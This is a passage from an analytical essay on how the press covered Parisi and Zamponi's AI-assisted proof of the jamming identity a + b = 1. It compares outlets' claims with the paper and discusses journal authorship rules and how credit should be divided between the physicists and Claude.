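### Who did their own reporting

La Repubblica spoke to Parisi, while Live Science and Physics World obtained new comments from Zamponi. Live Science, whose reporter Benjamin Skuse has a doctorate in applied mathematics, interviewed Zamponi by email. In that interview, Zamponi described reading the proof on an aeroplane and suggested that a pure mathematician might have found it. He explained to Physics World why the conversation is public. He also said he was concerned that language models encourage poor-quality papers and strain peer review, and called for new ways of teaching students to use them.

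Bucci had no interview but read the preprint closely, and described what had been missing more precisely than most later reports. According to Bucci, nobody had managed to prove the identity from the model's equations. Many later reports shorten this to say that nobody could explain it.

Live Science and Physics World quote only Zamponi, so neither article includes an outside specialist's assessment of the proof. InternetUA cites the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin, but only for a general remark that AI is good at finding patterns and literature that people miss. IOP Publishing, a publisher of the paper, also owns Physics World, whose report is one of the two most detailed. The article does not mention this connection, though the connection does not make its account less accurate.

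Even reporters with good access introduced small changes. Avico quotes Zamponi as saying that Claude "seemed" to have slightly more advanced mathematical reasoning. In Physics World this becomes a plain statement that Claude's coding and mathematical reasoning are more advanced than those of similar models. Parisi and Zamponi report no comparison between models in their paper.

### Six recurring claims

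The table compares six claims from the coverage with the paper and the earlier literature.

| Claim | What is accurate | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle was "decades-old" | Parisi's method for breaking replica symmetry, on which the theory rests, dates from 1979 | Physicists first reported the relation in October 2013, less than 13 years before the proof |
| Nobody had made progress since 2014 | Nobody had published a proof from the equations at jamming alone | Franz, Parisi, Zamponi and colleagues derived the relation in 2017 from the over-compressed side |
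| Forty prompts produced the proof | The conversation contains 40 prompts | The first part was numerical, and the request for a proof came only at the end |
| The errors in the first version were minor | The central idea was right from the start | Neither the paper nor the longer press reports identify the errors |
| The proof needed no outside assumptions | It uses nothing from Wyart's mechanical argument | It takes the equations, the condition D = 2N and the form of the solution near jamming from the 2014 theory |
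| Claude solved the problem alone | Opus 4.7 derived most of the proof with little supervision, according to the paper | The physicists chose the problem, supplied the conjecture, pointed out inconsistencies, and checked and edited the text |

**The age of the puzzle.** The mistake of calling the puzzle decades old appears mostly in headlines. Gizmodo used "Decades-Long" two weeks before Live Science, whose headline is nearly the same as the one on SISSA Medialab's page but has "decades-old" instead of "decade-old". The Live Science article itself correctly gives the age as more than a decade. Editors often write headlines without the reporter, which may be why the two disagree. Phys.org's headline gives ten years, and TechNews' gives 12, which is the closest.

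Live Science writes that after a decade "no progress had been made" in finding either the new physical concepts or the reason why a + b = 1. The 2017 derivation contradicts the claim about the reason, but a reporter could easily have missed it because the preprint does not cite it.

Live Science also reports that the physicists thought they had tried exhaustively to solve the problem. That is hard to reconcile with their statement in the paper that they had not tried the approach that worked. Both could be true if they had exhausted only the ideas they considered promising.

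It is not entirely clear what the figure of 40 prompts covers. Parisi and Zamponi write that "the conversation" contains 40 prompts, but they deposited "conversations", in the plural, and used Sonnet 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7. The count may therefore exclude Sonnet's refinements. A headline in Il Fatto Quotidiano, also carried by Zazoom, refers to days of instruction and guidance. Forty prompts could easily fill several days if the physicists examined the numerical results between prompts.

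**The errors.** Descriptions of the first version vary more than those of anything else in the story.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Description of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Parisi and Zamponi | "Some inconsistencies" |
| Early July | Lee | A lot of errors |
| 5 July | Avico | Errors |
| 6 July | InternetUA | Many gross errors |
| 16 July | Live Science | Some errors that required revision |
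| 7 August | Physics World | "Minor mathematical errors" |

InternetUA's "gross" is the least reliable description, because its account is two steps removed from Gizmodo's. The magazine that used "minor" had spoken to Zamponi, who knew what the errors were but was describing a paper he co-wrote. "Minor" is plausible if it means that the test function and the central identity survived. But a missing step in a proof can be serious even when the main idea is right. The argument here, for example, is incomplete unless it shows that K is not zero. Judging how serious the errors were would require comparing the drafts in the archived conversation with the published proof.

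Live Science's statement about outside assumptions is correct if it refers to the new physical concepts the physicists had expected to need. But a reader could take it to mean that the proof assumes nothing, whereas the preprint has a separate section on its assumptions.

Physics World gives a similar impression by contrasting Wyart's theory, which "relies nevertheless on some assumptions", with the infinite-dimensional theory. Both rely on assumptions, though of different kinds. The magazine adds that the two starting points lead to the same physical laws, but the paper proves only that the hierarchy of clusters implies Wyart's relations between the exponents.

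Headlines that presented Claude as working alone exaggerated only slightly, since the paper itself credits Opus 4.7 with most of the derivation. Other coverage exaggerated the human role. Il Fatto Quotidiano claimed in its headline that Claude would never have got there without days of guidance, and La Repubblica's introduction described Parisi and Claude sitting down together and correcting each other. This fits the conversation as a whole better than it fits the central step, which no account attributes to a human.

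Some reports also confuse the two models' roles. Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį mokslininkus gluminęs galvosūkis pagaliau išspręstas* (2026), a Lithuanian retelling of Live Science from 1 August, credits the key idea to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 together, although Sonnet only refined minor steps. Live Science does not name either version, so Lrytas must have taken the names from elsewhere, perhaps the paper's abstract, which lists both without separating their roles.

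### A sum that is "always" 1

Some articles also wrongly suggest that a and b vary from case to case while their sum stays fixed, an error that is less conspicuous but matters more for understanding the result. Live Science writes that a and b would "always add up to 1", Avico has a similar sentence, and Lrytas writes that the physicists could not explain why the relation always holds.

In the theory, however, a and b are single numbers, the same at every jamming density, so "always" is correct only in the sense that the sum is 1 at every density. Varying c in the equations changes the sum, so no rule makes every solution add up to 1, although a literal reading of "always" would suggest one.

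## Who deserves credit for the proof

Parisi and Zamponi are the paper's only authors. In the abstract, they write that they obtained the proof "through interaction with Claude" and verified it themselves. They describe the work of the two models in the introduction and cite the archived conversation as a reference. In the preprint's acknowledgements, they thank Charbonneau, Kurchan and Urbani for the earlier collaboration, but nobody at Anthropic. Avico, by contrast, introduces the two physicists and Claude to Italian readers as a "trio".

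Readers can usually tell from the names on a paper who had the ideas and who will answer for any mistakes. Here the central idea came from a program that cannot answer for mistakes, so that responsibility falls to someone else.

### Why Claude is not an author

IOP Publishing's *Author roles and responsibilities* lists four conditions for authorship, taken from an international body of medical journal editors. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it.

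Claude arguably meets the first two conditions, since it produced the central identity and wrote the first draft. It cannot meet the other two in any useful sense, because even if someone got Claude to write that it approves the final version, the statement would not bind anyone. Neither Parisi nor Zamponi found the test function, but both meet all four conditions because they chose the problem, checked the proof, edited the draft and stand behind the result.

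The publisher, IOP Publishing, argues in *Generative AI Tools* that such tools "cannot be legally accountable for published work" and cannot think critically about what they produce. The version in force in November 2026 does not explicitly ban AI authors, but it makes the named authors fully responsible for everything in a paper, including anything an AI contributed.

Other organisations are more direct. IOP Publishing's *Ethical policy for journals* commits the company to the principles of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals. COPE's *Generative AI Policy* rules out AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the same rule for the society's journals, also on grounds of accountability.

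The claim about critical thinking is the weaker of IOP Publishing's two reasons. Claude did repair the inconsistencies in its early version, although only after the physicists had noticed them. The claim about accountability is stronger, but the publisher sometimes gives credit without accountability. A person who died before submission can still be a co-author if their intellectual contribution was significant and a relative or legal representative consents. Such a co-author cannot approve the final version or reply to a reader who finds an error.

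Crediting a dead colleague honours a person and completes the record of a career, and it is far from clear that Claude has a comparable interest in being named. Anthropic could arguably act as Claude's representative, but it would then be consenting to a byline that advertises its own product. Readers learn what Claude did from the abstract and introduction, so they would gain little from seeing its name among the authors.

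The paper states that the equation for J has a family of solutions, but there is only one for each value of c. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem. Parisi and Zamponi are accountable for it and would have to correct it, whether it began in Claude's draft or during their own editing.

IOP Publishing also requires authors to disclose any AI use that materially contributed to the research. In a separate statement within the acknowledgements, they must name the tool, describe how they used it and explain how far they checked its output. The preprint gives this information in the abstract and introduction instead, where more readers will see it.

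### Whose idea it was

Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" was the AI's. There is good reason to take this literally, since he and Parisi had known the equations for twelve years without thinking of f(1 − f), and they had no obvious reason to credit the AI with an idea of their own. If a young colleague had sent Parisi the same file, people would readily credit that colleague with the idea.

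There was arguably little left to find, because the 2014 theory had supplied the equations, the physicists had told Claude what the answer should be, and the choice of test function was almost forced. That made the step easier, but credit for the idea still belongs to whoever had it. It does limit how much of the whole result we should attribute to that idea, since without the 2014 theory there would have been no equation to multiply.

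Another objection is that the credit may belong to the mathematicians whose work Claude was trained on, or to the Anthropic employees who built the model. Bucci points out that language models have seen millions of examples of mathematical reasoning during training. But we do not assign credit this way for people's work. A student who learns integration by parts from a textbook does not share credit for later theorems with the textbook's author. Claude would owe credit to a particular mathematician only if it had reproduced that person's published argument, and nobody has identified such an argument.

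Zamponi told Live Science that it does not matter whether Claude matched patterns in the mathematical literature or did something closer to creative work, because the physicists "could not see the path forward, and Claude did". He is mostly right when it comes to deciding who found the step, since we credit people for their ideas without knowing what happened in their brains. But if the step closely matched one existing proof, its author would deserve a citation.

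The question also matters for predicting what models will do next. A program that recombines standard tools should do well on problems like this one but might fail on a problem that needs a new concept. Zamponi also seems to consider the question open, since he acknowledged that working with AI makes him reconsider what he means by reasoning, intuition and creativity.

In his interview with Physics World, Zamponi also called generative AI a "telescope for the mind", which fits awkwardly with crediting it with an intuition. Galileo gets the credit for discovering Jupiter's moons because he pointed the telescope and worked out what he was seeing. Parisi chose what to ask Claude, but Claude replied with an argument that gave a reason for each step, which is more like what a colleague would contribute than what a telescope does.

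### What it means to have steered the model

A headline on Zazoom attributes to Parisi the view that "AI had the idea but I steered it". The headline comes from Orizzonte Scuola's summary of his interview with La Repubblica, so an editor may have chosen the words. The Italian verb, *instradare*, means to set someone on a road, which suggests less control than guiding them the whole way.

Parisi had the idea of asking an AI, and he and Zamponi had Claude do the numerical work before asking it for a proof. They then found the inconsistencies in the early version of the proof.

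Guidance of this kind can be valuable even when the person giving it does not know the answer. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze*, the physicist Weiguo Yin describes working with an AI that often made mistakes. Yin did not know which direction was right, but helped the AI find the right moves by quickly spotting and blocking wrong ones.

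The known corrections to the proof came after Claude had proposed the central idea. Nobody has reported that Parisi or Zamponi rejected other approaches first, and they describe their supervision as "minimal". Their steering explains why Claude was working on this problem, and their corrections helped make the proof sound, but neither explains the choice of f(1 − f).

The numerical preparation might still have made that choice more likely, but nobody has published any attempts without it.

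### Generating steps and judging them

Bucci proposes a different division of labour. According to his headline, AI proves a theorem but the mathematician explains why it works. In the article he writes that language models are good at generating propositions under constraints. The prompt supplies some of these constraints, along with the definitions and equations. The steps must also be consistent with one another, and the strictest constraint is a formal language in which a computer checks every line. A chain of symbols that would only be plausible in conversation can become a proof if it meets these constraints.

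Talk of a "core intuition" leaves out the work of checking the proof. Claude's early version contained inconsistencies, and until someone had checked it, nobody had good grounds for believing that the proof was complete.

This division does not quite fit what happened, because Claude also repaired its own argument and wrote out the reasons for each step. Judging can also be done by a computer, as in Bucci's strictest test, so a complete formal check would do much of the checking that Parisi and Zamponi did by reading.

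The explanation is also less complete than the headline suggests. Parisi and Zamponi explain what the identity implies, namely that the theory of clusters within clusters reproduces Wyart's mechanical relations, but they say much less about why the sum should be 1. Their proof shows that the terms cancel, and they admit they had been looking for something deeper.

### Four meanings of "discovery"

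People use "discovery" to mean posing the question, finding the decisive step, checking the argument or understanding why the result matters. In this case different people, and one program, did these things, and much of the disagreement about credit disappears if we separate them.

All five physicists who wrote the 2014 paper deserve credit for posing the question, including three who did not co-write the new paper. Parisi later contributed by recognizing that the old question would suit an AI model.

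Claude deserves the credit for finding the f(1 − f) step. But Silvio Franz and colleagues had already published a derivation of a + b = 1 in 2017. The preprint does not cite it, and Franz appears in neither the references nor the acknowledgements. This is the preprint's clearest lapse of attribution.

Parisi and Zamponi did most of the checking, and the journal also had the paper reviewed. Their checking was enough to establish the theorem, although they missed the mistaken remark about extra solutions.

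In an article by Fortune (2026) about a different AI result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Buzzard knows without a calculator that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. The jamming proof does well by this standard, because anyone who knows the equations and remembers f(1 − f) can rebuild the rest.

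Buzzard's standard, however, concerns the argument, and a person can follow every line of an argument without knowing why the result matters. The identity a + b = 1 matters because of its connection with real forces and gaps, which the physicists and Wyart had understood since 2014. Claude's proof later settled whether that connection holds in the theory.

Claude found the proof's decisive step, but it is misleading to say that it discovered the jamming identity. It is also misleading to call Claude a tool that Parisi and Zamponi used to find their proof, because that leaves out where the step came from.

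### How other researchers have shared the credit

Park and Talagrand went further than Parisi and Zamponi when they published GPT-6 Astra's proof of Talagrand's conjecture. They put their names on the paper but claimed no credit for the proof, so their byline means only that they take responsibility for the contents. This is probably the clearest way to follow the journals' rules when a model has done nearly all the work. It would suit the jamming paper less well, because the physicists helped correct the argument and contributed to its background.

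In Yin's project, the final generalisation came from Yin, whereas for jamming the general argument came from Claude. Yin was studying a model of magnetism in which each spin, a tiny magnet, can take a fixed number of orientations. The AI used symmetry to solve the case of three orientations, which Yin had hesitated to attempt, in one day. Yin then compared the results for the two simplest cases, noticed a pattern and worked out a rigorous proof for any number of orientations. The AI deserves credit for the three-orientation case, and Yin for the general theorem.

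Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a physics result that Andrew Strominger, Alfredo Guevara and David Skinner obtained with a version of ChatGPT. Strominger had been sceptical when a former graduate student left academia for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Employees of an AI company who take part in research can meet all four conditions for authorship, so the company can be represented in a byline that excludes its model. The jamming paper avoids this complication because Parisi and Zamponi list only Italian and Chinese institutions.

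Credit is harder to assign when the exchange with the model is private. Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a later model, to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. When The Conversation published its article on the result, neither the prompts nor the output was public. The article calls the counterexample "Alpöge's discovery" and, in the same sentence, the latest of several breakthroughs "made by large language models". Both descriptions could be reasonable, but without the prompts, an outsider could not tell whether Alpöge had suggested where to look or had only asked for a counterexample.

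### Zamponi's next project

Zamponi is now working on random sequential addition, a way of filling space with spheres that never move. A computer picks a random position and places a sphere there if it would not overlap another sphere. Otherwise it picks another position. The process ends when no hole is large enough for another sphere.

The problem becomes more interesting in many dimensions, where the spheres are called hyperspheres. Zamponi mentions a connection with error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise. Each permitted message is the centre of a sphere, and noise moves the received signal away from that centre. If the spheres do not overlap and the signal stays inside its sphere, the receiver can tell which message was sent. Packing the spheres more tightly allows more messages.

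Zamponi has had to supply most of the concepts for this project himself, and he concludes that human guidance remains indispensable, "at least in this case". If we credit Claude with the central step in the jamming proof, then by the same standard we should credit Zamponi with most of the new work.

In *High-dimensional theory of the glass transition revisited*, Ikeda and Zamponi (2026) give an example of the kind of concept this subject needs. The usual replica theory assumes that every particle in a glass stays near the same place in all copies of the system. Ikeda and Zamponi allow a particle to be missing from its place in some copies, which represents the particle having hopped away. It is unclear whether this is the project Zamponi described to reporters.

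This change makes the glass less stable. In d dimensions, hard-sphere glasses now first appear at a density higher than the usual theory predicts, by a factor that grows as log d. Campos, Jenssen, Michelen and Sahasrabudhe proved that a version of random sequential addition can reach this density to leading order. Ikeda and Zamponi suggest that in high dimensions, methods that change the number of spheres can pack them more efficiently than methods that only move a fixed number around.

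The idea began with doubt about an assumption that the standard theory had always made. Such a doubt is much harder to put into one line than a request to prove a + b = 1, which may partly explain why Zamponi has found AI less useful for concepts here.

### The case for publishing conversations

Zamponi wants the public to be able to see how an AI arrived at a new idea. A transcript also helps to settle questions of credit, because it records who first wrote down f(1 − f), which inconsistencies the physicists pointed out, and how specific their prompts were. Press interviews are a poor substitute. For example, they give conflicting descriptions of the errors in Claude's first version.

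A transcript of one successful conversation is limited evidence because it would not show failed attempts elsewhere. IOP Publishing encourages authors to provide prompts and outputs, and may require them in fields where AI is central to the method. Providing them is easy for a project with 40 prompts, but few people would read the record of a project with thousands.

Publishing conversations also does little about Zamponi's main worry, the number of poor papers that language models encourage. "We desperately need to figure out how to filter and review this influx," he told Physics World. Reviewers can see from a transcript where an argument came from, but they still have to check whether it is correct, and the transcript gives them more to read.

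Publishers can filter out some bad papers by looking for signs of careless AI use. IOP Publishing usually rejects a manuscript that cites non-existent works and reserves the right to retract a published paper for the same reason. A false step in a plausible proof is harder to detect than an invented reference, because it takes an expert to find unless the proof is in a form that a computer can check.

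Roberto Trotta, a scientist at the research school SISSA in Trieste, worries about where those experts will come from. In SISSA's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), he warns of "AI scientific junk" and argues that students who prompt ChatGPT instead of learning to think scientifically will lose the skills needed to supervise AI. Zamponi's experience supports this concern. He could judge Claude's central idea quickly because he had helped derive the equations years earlier without AI.
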